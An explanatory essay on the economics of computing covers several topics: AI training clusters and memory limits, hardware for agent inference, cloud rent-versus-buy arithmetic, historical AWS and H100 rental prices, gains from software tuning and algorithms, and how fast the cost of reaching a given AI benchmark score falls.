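Larger systems don't save much power either. Performance per watt rose by 34% a year, and Pilz and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to more efficient chips. Colossus needed about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. A later site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of 700,000 H100s and needs about 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, based on Epoch AI's figures.

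OpenAI's computing capacity also grew through both expansion and better efficiency. According to Epoch AI, the electrical power of its data centres tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year. Computing capacity per watt therefore rose by about a third each year.

If all the trends continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would be about 100 times as fast as Colossus and cost $200 billion, or 29 times as much, so a dollar would buy about 3.5 times as much peak speed. But the machine would need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, and Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push companies towards splitting training runs between several sites. Chips would then have to exchange results over much longer distances.

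### How busy large clusters are

In published reports, large training runs mostly reach 30% to 55% of their hardware's peak speed. Google reported 46% for its PaLM model on 6,144 TPUs in 2022, and ByteDance reported 55% for a model on 12,288 Nvidia GPUs in 2024. Meta reported a lower figure than either, 41%, for Llama 3, but the chips, models and software differ too much to attribute the difference to cluster size.

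Meta's own tests give a better comparison. When Meta doubled the number of H100s from 8,192 to 16,384 and kept the number of examples per step the same, utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. Training became about 1.9 times as fast and cost only about 5% more.

The penalty grows because adding chips speeds up calculation more than communication. Suppose 8,000 chips spend nine seconds of each step calculating and one second exchanging corrections. With eight times as many chips, the calculation takes 1.1 seconds, but the exchange still takes about one second. Training is 4.7 times as fast but costs 1.7 times as much. Engineers can reduce the delay by having chips exchange one set of corrections while they calculate the next.

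Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph modelled how far this can go in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). They found that for a three-month run, utilisation starts to fall substantially above about 10²⁸ operations, and that a run of more than about 10³¹ would be infeasible even at low utilisation. The largest run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a twentieth of the first limit. At the average growth since 2020, about fivefold a year, runs would reach that limit in less than two years. Larger batches of examples, or models with fewer and wider layers, could raise both limits if training works equally well with them.

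Bigger clusters also break down more often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every three hours. With the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 200,000 chips, 12 times as large, would have one every 15 minutes. Meta still kept training more than 90% of the time, so it lost less computing capacity to failures than to idle arithmetic units. The larger cluster would have to recover much faster to do as well.

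### Why memory decides so much

A chip can only calculate with numbers that have reached its arithmetic units. If F is its peak speed, B the number of bytes it can read from memory each second, and I the number of operations the program does with each byte, then:

Highest possible speed = the smaller of F and B × I

Each second, an H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes and do 989 trillion 16-bit operations. To stay fully busy, it must do about 295 operations for every byte it reads.

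A language model writing for one user falls far short of this. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory. Each 16-bit parameter is two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte, so the H100 runs at about a third of 1% of its peak. When the model writes for 100 users at once, each parameter read serves all of them, and the chip can reach 34%. Tom's Hardware gives the same explanation for why serving many users at once makes the best use of a GPU. Training also reuses each parameter for many examples, so it can reach 40% or more.

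But each user needs a separate cache, where the model stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. Suppose the chips read 100 gigabytes of shared parameters and 5 gigabytes of cache per user. With one user, they read 105 gigabytes per token. With 100 users, they read 600 gigabytes to generate 100 tokens, or 6 gigabytes per token. The amount read per token falls by a factor of 17.5 instead of 100, and it can't fall below 5 gigabytes, however many users there are. The unshared cache limits the saving much as the indivisible part of a job limits the speedup in Amdahl's law.

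Answering quickly also reduces the saving. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports November tests of Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests at once, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 a second, or 161 for each user. If the system costs the same per hour in both cases, text that arrives five times as fast costs 61 times as much per token. At the higher load, though, one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token.

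### What AI agents gain from memory and fast links

AI agents put even more pressure on memory. An agent makes many requests to complete a task, and each request usually includes much of what came before. NVIDIA cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in which a single agent request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. In SemiAnalysis' test with real coding sessions, most of each request comes from the cache. The chips therefore need room to keep old conversations and a fast way to move them.

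Extra memory can help more than in proportion to its size, because the model takes up a fixed amount. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of fast memory in total, so a 500-gigabyte model leaves 140 for users' caches. Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves 1,804. Total memory is 3.6 times as large, but the space for caches is about 13 times as large. With a 400-gigabyte model, that space would be about eight times as large.

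A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the speed of the links between chips matters. In a typical H100 cluster, the links within a group of eight chips carry data about nine times as fast as the network between groups. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 puts 72 chips in one group, so a model can spread over many more chips without using the slower network.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how much agent work each chip could do, accounting for both memory and links between chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 scores about 25 times as high as an H100, though it is only 2.5 times as fast at 8 bits. A GB300 in a group of 72 scores about 1.9 times as high as a B300, a chip of the same generation, in a group of eight. The larger group therefore accounts for less than a factor of two, and most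 of the remaining gain must come from memory and other changes to the chip.

This can change whether computing appears to have become cheaper. If a GB300 costs four times as much to rent as an H100, each 8-bit operation at peak speed costs 60% more on the GB300, but each agent costs about a sixth as much to run, according to the index.

The index is a model, but measured results also show a big difference. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI, replays coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 57.5 agents per GPU for the GB300 and 1.4 for the H200, a ratio of 41. Per megawatt, the ratio is 24. Tests like this can exaggerate the gap, because a chip that barely meets the required speed can serve very few agents. If the required speed were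 lower, the older chip would compare better.

Not every new chip brings these gains. In one of SemiAnalysis' tests with a large open model, the GB300 produced 17% more text per second than the GB200, but the GB200 was 7% cheaper per token. Both come in groups of 72, so this upgrade didn't add any benefit from linking more chips.

The best chip also depends on the work. *Heterogeneous Computing*, a 2026 paper on hardware for agents, reports that the amount of calculation agents need for each byte of memory varies widely between uses. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a test of AI hardware from Edinburgh and Imperial College London, says that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same." According to AWS guidance cited by Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia's L40S GPU has 2.5 times the throughput of the small L4 at 1.7 times the cost, while the H100 has 3.5 times the throughput at three times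 the cost. For a model small enough to fit on it, the L40S therefore does about 26% more work per dollar than the H100.

The index also explains why agent capacity grew 4.6-fold and 8-bit computing capacity only 2.6-fold in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. A growing share of the world's chips had more memory and better links. Suppose new systems do ten times as much agent work per 8-bit operation as old ones, as the GB300 does compared with the H100. A rise in their share of all computing capacity from 20% to 44% would be enough to make agent capacity grow 1.77 times as fast as computing capacity, matching the gap Li found.

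Once nearly all chips are of the new kind, that source of growth runs out, and agent capacity can grow faster than computing capacity only if later systems improve memory and links again. Cheaper storage may help. In a test that Nexithon Technologies describes, the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius let eight B300s keep old conversations on shared solid-state drives. The chips produced 3.7 times as many tokens per hour as when they used only their own fast memory, because they had less to recalculate. WEKA sells this kind of storage, so it has an interest in the result. The gain would presumably be smaller for chips with more memory or on less crowded servers.

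### The work left on CPUs

Agents also run programs, search files and call other services, and most of this happens on CPUs. According to Quartz (2026), AMD says that data centres used to need one CPU for every four or eight GPUs but are moving towards one for every GPU. AMD sells both and benefits from higher CPU sales, but the direction of the shift follows from Amdahl's law. If an agent spends 30% of its time waiting for tools, even an infinitely fast GPU would make it only 3.3 times as fast.

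The GPU can serve other agents during the wait, so the delay need not waste money. But the CPU work still costs money, and its price falls more slowly. Suppose a task costs 80 cents on AI chips and 20 cents on CPUs. If the AI chip work gets 33% cheaper each year and the CPU work 14%, the task costs about 20 cents after five years, nearly half of it for CPUs. After ten years it costs about 6 cents, three-quarters of it for CPUs. The total falls 27% a year in the first five years but 22% a year in the next five, even though the price of each part keeps falling at the same rate.

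## Whether cloud computing passes lower costs to users

Many companies that run agents, databases or websites rent all their machines from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, so a cheaper chip saves them money only if the provider lowers its price. But renting can also make computing cheaper even when chips haven't improved, because a shared machine is idle less of the time.

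### Why a shared machine can cost less

A company that owns its servers needs enough of them for its busiest hours. Suppose it uses ten on average, with a standard deviation of five, and buys 20 so that it rarely runs out. On average, half of them are idle. A hundred such companies would own 2,000 servers. If their busy hours are unrelated, a provider that serves them all with the same safety margin needs far fewer:

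Servers needed = N × m + 2 × s × √N

N is the number of customers, m is each customer's average use and s is the standard deviation of that use. For 100 customers, the provider needs 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 servers. Utilisation, the share of hours in which a server does useful work, rises from 50% to 91%, so each useful hour costs 45% less.

Sharing servers saves nothing if all the customers are busy at once, as they might be on weekday mornings. It also can't keep lowering costs, because a provider whose servers are already busy 91% of the time can cut costs by at most another 9% this way.

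Large providers also pay less for hardware. The consultancy IntuitionLabs puts the retail price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. A typical hyperscaler pays $31,250 for the chip and its share of the server, network and storage, which is less than a small buyer pays for the chip alone at the top of that range. Customers can also move to a new chip as soon as the provider has it, and the provider then rents the old one to someone with less demanding work.

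Against these savings, customers also pay for the provider's profit, buildings, staff and networks, and for idle machines kept ready for unexpected demand. Moving data out of a cloud is slow and very expensive, according to Fortune (2016). Nguyen, an economist who has studied cloud prices, suspects that new customers often keep their old equipment as a backup and so pay for both for a while.

The balance between renting and buying computers has shifted before. From the mid-1950s, companies sold time on large shared computers, and the cost per user fell as the machines got bigger. The business flourished for about 30 years, then collapsed when personal computers made small machines cheap (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2021, *The Rise of Cloud Computing*). Today's cloud providers use much the same kinds of chip that their customers could buy, so more of their advantage has to come from keeping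 machines busy.

### On-demand, reserved and spot prices

Customers can pay for a machine in several ways, which differ mainly in who bears the cost of idle time. An on-demand customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time, so the provider bears the cost of idle machines. A reserved machine costs less per hour, but the customer pays in advance for a set amount of time, whether or not they use it. On the spot market, customers bid for spare machines and may get none if others bid more. Spot prices are usually lower than on-demand prices, so the spot market suits work that can wait.

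Amazon's Lambda service, launched in 2014, goes further than on-demand rental and charges only while a customer's code is running.

On-demand prices poorly reflect monthly changes in demand. SemiAnalysis explains that GPU providers usually keep the on-demand price fixed and let utilisation vary. They change the price only when too many machines are idle, or when all are rented and they expect that to continue. A chart of advertised prices therefore stays flat for long periods and then jumps suddenly.

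### When buying becomes cheaper

Someone who rents on demand pays only for the hours they use, while an owner pays for most of the machine's cost at all hours. Buying is cheaper above this utilisation:

Break-even utilisation = F ÷ (R − E)

F is what the machine costs its owner per hour, whether or not it is in use. R is the hourly rent, and E is the cost of electricity for an hour of use.

The $250,000 eight-chip H100 server, with the same four-year life and 10% interest as before, has a capital cost of $9 an hour. If space, staff and repairs add $2, F is $11 an hour. Electricity for the chips costs $0.73 an hour. According to SemiAnalysis, on-demand H100s mostly cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour each in December 2025. At the middle of that range, renting eight costs $20.80 an hour. At that price, buying is cheaper if the server is in use more than 55% of the time, or 92 hours a week.

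A team that needs the server for 40 hours a week would pay $832 a week to rent it or about $1,880 to own it. If the server ran day and night, renting would cost about $3,490 a week and owning about $1,970.

| Change to the example | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Rent of $3.00 per chip | 47% |
| Rent of $2.20 per chip | 65% |
| Three-year life | 67% |
| Chips bought at $40,000 each | 75% |
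| Rent falls by 22% a year | 75% |

The last row matters because a buyer locks in the cost of four years of computing on the day of purchase, while a renter pays less if prices fall. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell by about 22% a year between late 2023 and December 2025.

Those contracts charge for every hour, so renters no longer save money when the chips are idle. At the middle of the December range, renting eight chips on contract cost $13.80 an hour, while owning a server in constant use cost $11.73. Owning is cheaper at first, but if contract prices fall by more than about 12% a year, renting one year at a time is cheaper over the four years, even for a server in constant use. Contract prices rose in 2026, so people who bought in late 2025 did better than they would have if the previous trend had continued.

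### More computing at once

Renting makes it much easier for a small customer to do a big job quickly, but each operation costs the same on many rented chips as on one. At $2.60 an hour, a job that needs 1,000 hours of H100 time costs $2,600, whether it runs on one chip for six weeks or on 1,000 chips for one hour. This assumes that the job divides perfectly, and few jobs do. Buying 1,000 chips with their servers and network would cost about $31 million.

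Scale does lower the cost per unit for customers whose own machines would mostly sit idle, and it can for those who commit to a lot of computing. AWS charges less per terabyte for storage above certain amounts, and a large, long contract can reduce the provider's own costs. SemiAnalysis describes AI companies signing four- and five-year deals for tens of thousands of chips, which providers use to borrow on better terms. If the interest rate in the server example fell from 10% to 6%, the capital cost would fall by about 9%. How much of that saving the customer gets depends on the negotiation.

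### Amazon's prices from 2009 to 2022

The best evidence on whether providers pass on savings comes from AWS, which has posted its prices online since 2009. Byrne and colleagues collected 4,079 past prices for on-demand machines in three US regions from archived web pages. They compared prices in each quarter with those in the next, adjusting for processor power, memory, storage and operating system. Their price index fell from 100 in early 2009 to 48.7 in late 2016.

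| Period | Index at start and end | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2009 to fourth quarter of 2013 | 100 to 78.0 | −5.1% a year |
| Fourth quarter of 2013 to first quarter of 2014 | 78.0 to 56.2 | −28% in one quarter |
| First quarter of 2014 to fourth quarter of 2016 | 56.2 to 48.7 | −5.0% a year |

Byrne and colleagues give an average fall of 7% a year for the whole period, but their index implies about 9%. Their claim that prices fell faster from 2014 onwards is true only if the big cut at the start of 2014 is included in the later period. The index then stayed flat for seven quarters, and its average fall over the rest of the period was the same as before the cut.

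The same cut may explain why Deutsche Bank estimated a faster fall in prices. According to Fortune, the bank found that frequent price cuts peaked in early 2014 and that AWS's basic services had since become 10% to 20% cheaper each year. If the 2014 cut is included, the index falls by 14% a year, which is within the bank's range.

Coyle and Nguyen's *Cloud Computing and National Accounting* (2018) found that UK cloud prices also fell significantly, both before and after adjusting for quality. ESCoE's *Measurement issues in the digital economy* summarises this research and reports that quality-adjusted prices may have fallen by up to 5.5% a quarter, or about 20% a year.

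Coyle and Hampton extended the series to the end of 2022 for two popular sizes of AWS machine. Adjusted for general inflation, prices fell fastest around late 2013, when rivals entered the UK market, and more slowly from the mid-2010s. The quality-adjusted and unadjusted prices diverged around late 2013, so customers were getting part of the saving as faster machines. Coyle and Hampton took the speed improvements from AWS's press releases. If AWS says a new machine is 14% faster and charges the same for it, the quality-adjusted index falls by 12%, whether or not customers' programs speed up that much.

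AWS's prices fell much more slowly than the cost of CPUs. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of running many tasks at once on CPUs fell by 21% to 22% a year from 2005 to 2015. AWS didn't necessarily keep the difference, because a provider also pays for buildings, power and staff. If servers made up half of a provider's costs in 2009 and became 21% cheaper each year, while the other half stayed the same, its total costs would have fallen by 42% by late 2016, less than the 51% fall in the index of AWS prices.

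On-demand prices may also understate what large customers saved. Byrne and colleagues had no data on how much of each machine type AWS sold, so they weighted all types equally. They suspect that customers' costs fell faster than on-demand prices as customers moved to reserved machines and earned volume discounts. That faster decline ends once a customer has finished moving.

### Was renting ever a hundred times dearer?

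Cloud computing in 2015 seemed to cost about a hundred times as much as other computing, according to the research group AI Impacts. Its *Current FLOPS prices* (2015), later updated with 2017 prices, put the gap at 100 to 1,000 times.

Most of that gap comes from how AI Impacts made the comparison rather than from renting. It compared a rented CPU machine with graphics cards that people could buy, so it was largely measuring the difference between CPUs and GPUs. It also used the CPU machine's speed in a test but the graphics cards' peak speed, which it thought could overstate their real speed by up to a factor of ten.

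A comparison of similar hardware gives a much smaller gap. In April 2015, the rented machine, which had 18 processor cores, cost $1.17 an hour with three years paid in advance, or about $30,700 in total. An 18-core Intel processor cost $5,190 at the time. Owning a server with that processor would cost roughly $7,800, using AI Impacts' figures of 36% extra for the rest of the server and about $700 for electricity. Renting was about four times as expensive, before counting the owner's space and staff.

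By October 2017, the rent had fallen to $0.621 an hour, about twice the cost of owning at the 2015 hardware price. The rent fell by 22% a year, much faster than the on-demand index. This suggests that customers who made long commitments gained more, though AI Impacts was not sure the machine's hardware had stayed the same.

Renting a Google TPU also looked expensive in AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units*. The TPU provided about 1 billion FLOP/s per dollar, while the cheapest graphics cards provided roughly 3 to 30 billion at peak speed. But nobody outside Google could buy a TPU, so this comparison also mixes two kinds of chip.

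By late 2025, the gap between the cost of renting and owning the same chip was small. AI Impacts' method spreads the purchase price over three years and ignores other costs. By that method, an H100 bought for $26,000 costs $0.99 an hour, and an on-demand price of $2.60 is 2.6 times as high. Adding the costs of the server, interest, electricity, space and staff from the rent-or-buy example brings the cost of owning to $1.47 an hour at constant use. On-demand rental cost 1.8 times that much, and a typical one-year contract cost 1.2 times.

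### H100 rents before the shortage

H100 rental prices are useful evidence because they fell while the chip stayed the same. The prices below are from SemiAnalysis, whose composite index gives extra weight to the biggest clouds.

| Price per H100 per hour | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
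| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| December 2025 | $2.81 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–2.00 |

The composite price fell by 58% in a little over two years. A customer who paid that price got about 48% more computing per dollar each year, nearly the same as Epoch AI's growth rate for newly bought AI chips. Customers on one-year contracts gained less, about 28% a year, because they started from a much lower price. The composite price was more than twice the typical contract price in late 2023 and 1.6 times as high by December 2025.

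### How far competition explains the falls

Better hardware can explain the fall in H100 rental prices only indirectly, because the composite price had already dropped 41% by the last quarter of 2024, when Blackwell chips were only just arriving. SemiAnalysis reports that providers then had plenty of GPUs and competed hard to keep them in use. They also wanted to earn what they could before the next generation pushed rents down, so the prospect of better chips probably added to the pressure to cut prices.

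By the end of 2025, competition had removed most of the margin on contracts. A quarter of one-year contracts cost $1.45 an hour or less, about the same as the $1.47 it cost to own and run the chip. Rents can fall further in a glut, because an owner who has already paid for a chip is better off renting it out for anything above the roughly $0.34 an hour it costs to run. But few companies would buy more chips at such rents, so a lasting fall would require cheaper machines.

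AWS's big price cut in early 2014 is harder to interpret. Without it, the US index would have ended 2016 at about 68 instead of 49. Byrne and colleagues suspect that AWS was responding to Microsoft, which began posting its cloud prices at about the same time. Google didn't post its own until late 2014, so its published prices can't have prompted the cut. AWS made the cut by replacing most of its range with much better machines at similar prices, rather than simply charging less for the same ones. Customers therefore saved money because the hardware had improved, though they got the saving when they did probably because of competition.

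Competition may still have more room to lower general cloud prices than the prices of H100 contracts. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns "substantially above their cost of capital" on cloud services, meaning that customers paid more than enough to cover the machines and a normal profit. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful” cloud dominance* reports that the two companies together take up to 70% of British customers' cloud spending, and that they disputed the findings. The final decision in the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, published in July 2025, recommended that the regulator prioritise investigating whether both companies should come under its special powers over digital markets.

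## How far better software makes up for slower hardware

A customer whose cloud provider keeps prices flat can still pay less by getting the same result from fewer machine hours. The fixed-capability price (the lowest cost of doing a given task to a given standard) includes this saving as well as any saving on hardware. For a single program, the cost is:

Cost of a task = N × H ÷ (3,600 × F × u)

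N is the number of operations the task needs, H is the machine's price per hour, F is its peak speed in operations per second, and u is the share of that speed the program reaches. Cheaper hardware lowers H ÷ F. Programmers can raise u by tuning their code to the machine, or lower N by finding a better algorithm (the procedure a program follows). AI developers can also lower N by training a smaller model to do what only a larger one could do before.

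### Tuning code to the machine

In a 2020 article in *Science*, Charles Leiserson of MIT and colleagues multiplied two large tables of numbers to show how much speed ordinary code can waste. Leiserson's *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (2018) gives the time for each step of the same example. Each table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so the multiplication takes about 137 billion operations. The example runs on an AWS server with 18 processor cores.

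| Version of the program | Running time | Speedup over previous version | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.8 hours | – | 1 |
| Java | 40 minutes | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 19 minutes | 2.1 | 18 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 seconds | 6.5 | 118 |
| Compiler set to optimise | 55 seconds | 3.3 | 385 |
| All 18 cores in use | 3.0 seconds | 18 | 6,921 |
| Tables split into blocks | 1.8 seconds | 1.7 | 11,772 |
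| Blocks split repeatedly | 1.3 seconds | 1.4 | 16,197 |
| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 seconds | 1.9 | 30,272 |
| Vector instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 seconds | 1.8 | 53,292 |

Python is slow because an interpreter has to decode each statement every time the program reaches it. A C compiler does that work once, before the program runs.

The order of the loops matters because each table is stored in memory row by row, and the processor fetches 64 bytes at a time, enough for eight numbers. The first C program runs down the columns of one table, so it uses only one number from each fetch before jumping 4,096 places. Swapping two loops makes it run along the rows, so it uses all eight.

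Splitting the tables into blocks lets the processor reuse numbers while they are still in its fast memory. Calculating 4,096 results takes 16.8 million memory accesses if they form a single row, but only half a million if they form a square block. Vector instructions then apply one operation to several numbers at once.

Using all the cores helps only if the programmer divides the right loop among them. When Leiserson divided the innermost loop, the program took 532 seconds, nearly ten times as long as on a single core.

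The total speedup equals almost 16 doublings, or 31 years of progress at one doubling every two years. But a programmer can take each step only once. The final version reaches 42% of the machine's peak speed, so perfect code would be only 2.4 times as fast. A later chip with more cores or wider vector instructions would allow further gains, but those would come from the hardware, and the programmer would probably have to find the best block size again.

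The saving in money can also be much smaller than the speedup. Spreading the work over all 18 cores saves almost no money if other programs could have used the 17 idle ones, and the total saving is then about 3,000-fold.

Most people with large tables to multiply would call a ready-made library rather than start from plain Python. Intel's library took 0.41 seconds in the 2018 lecture. In a later MIT lecture, Schardl (2023) puts it at about 0.30 seconds on repeated calls, which is faster than the hand-tuned code. Leiserson told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that most applications won't see gains of this size.

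Much ordinary software is also slow because programmers save time by adapting existing code, for example by using a general speech recogniser in a device that only needs to tell "yes" from "no". MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives the example of a program with twenty layers of adapted code, each 80% as efficient as custom code. The program would be about 87 times slower than it could be (MIT CSAIL rounds this to 100). Removing the waste could mean rewriting most of the program.

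Whether tuning is worthwhile depends on the size of the computing bill. If tuning costs $50,000 and cuts the bill by 20%, it pays for itself within a year only if the bill is at least $250,000 a year. A company that spends $10 million a year on the same program would save $2 million a year. This is why companies such as Google and Amazon can profit from small improvements that most firms would ignore.

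Tuning software is more worthwhile when hardware improves slowly. In the early 2000s, a programmer who doubled a program's speed saved the buyer about a year and a half of waiting for cheaper CPUs. If costs fall by 14% a year, as Coyle and Hampton's appendix suggests they did after 2017, the same work saves four and a half years. AI training has less room for such gains because large runs already reach 30% to 55% of the chips' peak speed. Even perfect use of the chips would make a run only about two to three times cheaper.

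### Algorithms improve in jumps

Better algorithms can save far more than tuning, but the gains are very uneven. In 2010, scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas algorithms had improved much more than processors. Their evidence came from one kind of program, the linear solver.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson studied 113 families of algorithms, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family is all the methods that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new method as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem, n.

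About half of the families improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, because their first methods needed a number of steps that grew exponentially with the size of the problem, and later methods avoided that growth. Faster hardware could not have had the same effect on those problems.

The gain also depends on the size of the problem, n. In the search for a point's nearest neighbour among n points, better methods cut the number of steps from about n to about log₂ n. This makes the search 15 times as fast with 100 points and nearly 4 million times as fast with 100 million.

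| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The hardware rate in this comparison is the average growth of SPEC integer benchmark scores from 1978 to 2017, which includes the fastest decades. CPUs have improved more slowly since those decades, but algorithms may not compare better with recent hardware, because their progress seems to have slowed too. Researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families in the 1970s and smaller shares in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms were already as good as mathematically possible.

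Annual averages are also misleading because a typical family of algorithms has had only one or two improvements since its first algorithm, so a user may see an enormous gain one year and then nothing for decades. One such family arranges data in a tree so that searches are as quick as possible. The first method took exponential time. Donald Knuth found a much faster one in 1971, and two other researchers found a still faster one the same year. Fifty years later, nobody had found an exact method whose running time grew more slowly with the amount of data.

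### When fewer operations save money

Theorists usually compare algorithms by how fast the number of steps grows with the problem's size, n, and ignore constant factors, which can be large. By this measure, a method that takes 1,000 × n steps is better than one that takes n² steps, but it is slower when n is less than 1,000.

Constant factors usually change these gains little. Sherry and Thompson worked out step counts that include the constants for the first and last algorithms in 65% of their families, and the gains were nearly the same as before. Multiplying tables of numbers is an exception. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors need far fewer steps for enormous tables, but their constants are so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working version. Simpler fast methods save fewer steps in theory, but some of them run faster than Intel's library on tables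 of modest size.

The same question arises for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about n × log n operations for n samples. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that about n × √(log n) are enough, and that no method can do better in the standard model, which allows only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. Andreas Maier describes the result, which has a computer-checked proof, in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026).

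If the constants were equal, the new method would need fewer operations by a factor of √(log₂ n), which is 4.5 for a million numbers and 5.5 for a billion. If its constant were five times as large, it would need fewer operations only when there were more than about 34 million numbers. If its constant were ten times as large, it would break even at about 10³⁰ numbers, far more than any computer can store.

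Even a real reduction in arithmetic might not save time. For a million numbers, each with two 32-bit parts, the standard method does about 100 operations per number and moves at least 16 bytes. That is about six operations per byte, while an H100 can do 20 ordinary 32-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. The chip therefore spends most of its time waiting for memory, so a method with less arithmetic would be faster only if it also moved less data.

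### The price of a given AI score

In AI, the usual way to measure the price of a fixed capability is by the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test. Gundlach and colleagues took the lowest prices per token from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on three tests. The number of tokens matters because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them.

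They then fitted this equation to each test:

log(price) = a + b × log[s ÷ (1 − s)] + c × t

Here s is the model's score, as a share of the maximum, and t is time in years. The estimate of c shows how fast the price changes at a fixed score. The main results leave out any model with a lower score and a higher price than an earlier model, because a careful buyer would not choose it.

| Test | Annual fall in price, best-value models | 90% interval | Annual fall in price, all models |
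|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 5.3 times | 2.4–11.5 | 3.8 times |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3–25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7 times | 0.7–32.2 | 1.6 times |

The headline estimate that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year is well supported for science and mathematics. For software repair, it rests on 13 data points, which are also consistent with rising prices.

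To separate the effects of technology and competition on prices, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, because competition stops the companies that host them from charging much more than their chips cost. They divided the fall in the price of open models by the fall in the price of hardware and attributed the rest to algorithms. They attributed the difference between open models and others to competition.

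| Part of the annual fall in price | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| All together | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

Gundlach and colleagues make a small mistake in their hardware figure by treating Rahman's 30% annual rise in performance per dollar as a 30% annual fall in cost. Correcting this raises the estimated improvement from algorithms to about 3.6 times a year, while using Epoch AI's newer 49% growth rate for AI chips gives 3.1 times. Their conclusion of roughly three times a year still holds.

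"Algorithms" here means everything left over, including better training data and better-tuned software. Two of the main techniques are distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, and mixture of experts, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the price of achieving a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than hardware alone would explain. Buyers who kept switching to the best-value model got the big savings.

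### Why other estimates differ

The price of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark has fallen even faster, about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the cheapest way to reach set scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives the same average for the period since 2023.

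In their best-known example, the price fell much faster than that average. In January 2025, OpenAI released a model that could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do it for 0.04 cents. The price fell by a factor of about 80 a year, but this was just after that level of performance became available, when prices fall fastest. Roodman and Bye find that prices initially fall by a factor of 75 a year, slowing to 4.7 after two years. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until others catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and it would be a mistake to project the early rate far into the future.

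A reader of their article pointed out that AI companies also make losses, so investors may be paying for some of the fall.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline in token prices. The price of a given model fell by about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for quality, token prices fell by 52% a year, or a factor of 2.1. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, used more tokens as each token got cheaper. This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who also count the tokens used. One likely reason is that their main results follow the best-value models, while Zhu's data cover 3,208 models, many of them poor value, from 86 providers.

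Other estimates concern the computation needed to train a model rather than run it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues combined about 40 benchmarks into a single scale, placed about 200 models on it, and estimated how much of the improvement in leading models came from using more computation in training. Epoch AI reports the result that each year, developers need about one-sixth as much computation as the year before to train a model of the same capability.

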